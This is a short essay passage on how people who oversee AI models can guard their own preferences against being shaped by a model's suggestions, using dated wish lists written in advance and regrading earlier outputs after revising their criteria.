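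Overseers can reduce this influence by writing down what they want before seeing what a model offers. They could first write a wish list alone, including anything they think impossible, and keep a dated copy. They could then use a warning and a target to lengthen the list before seeing a model's suggestions or a demonstration. If the reanalysis was already on the list and marked impossible, the demonstration changed the overseer's belief that it couldn't be done but did not create the wish. The overseer could also recheck the items marked impossible whenever a new model arrives, as Anthropic's engineer did with the parts of a harness.

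If the reanalysis was not on the list, it is harder to tell whether the demonstration made the overseer want it. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people reassess earlier outputs after changing their criteria, as teachers regrade work after revising a rubric. An overseer who still rates the old summaries highly may not need the reanalysis as much as the new criterion implies.
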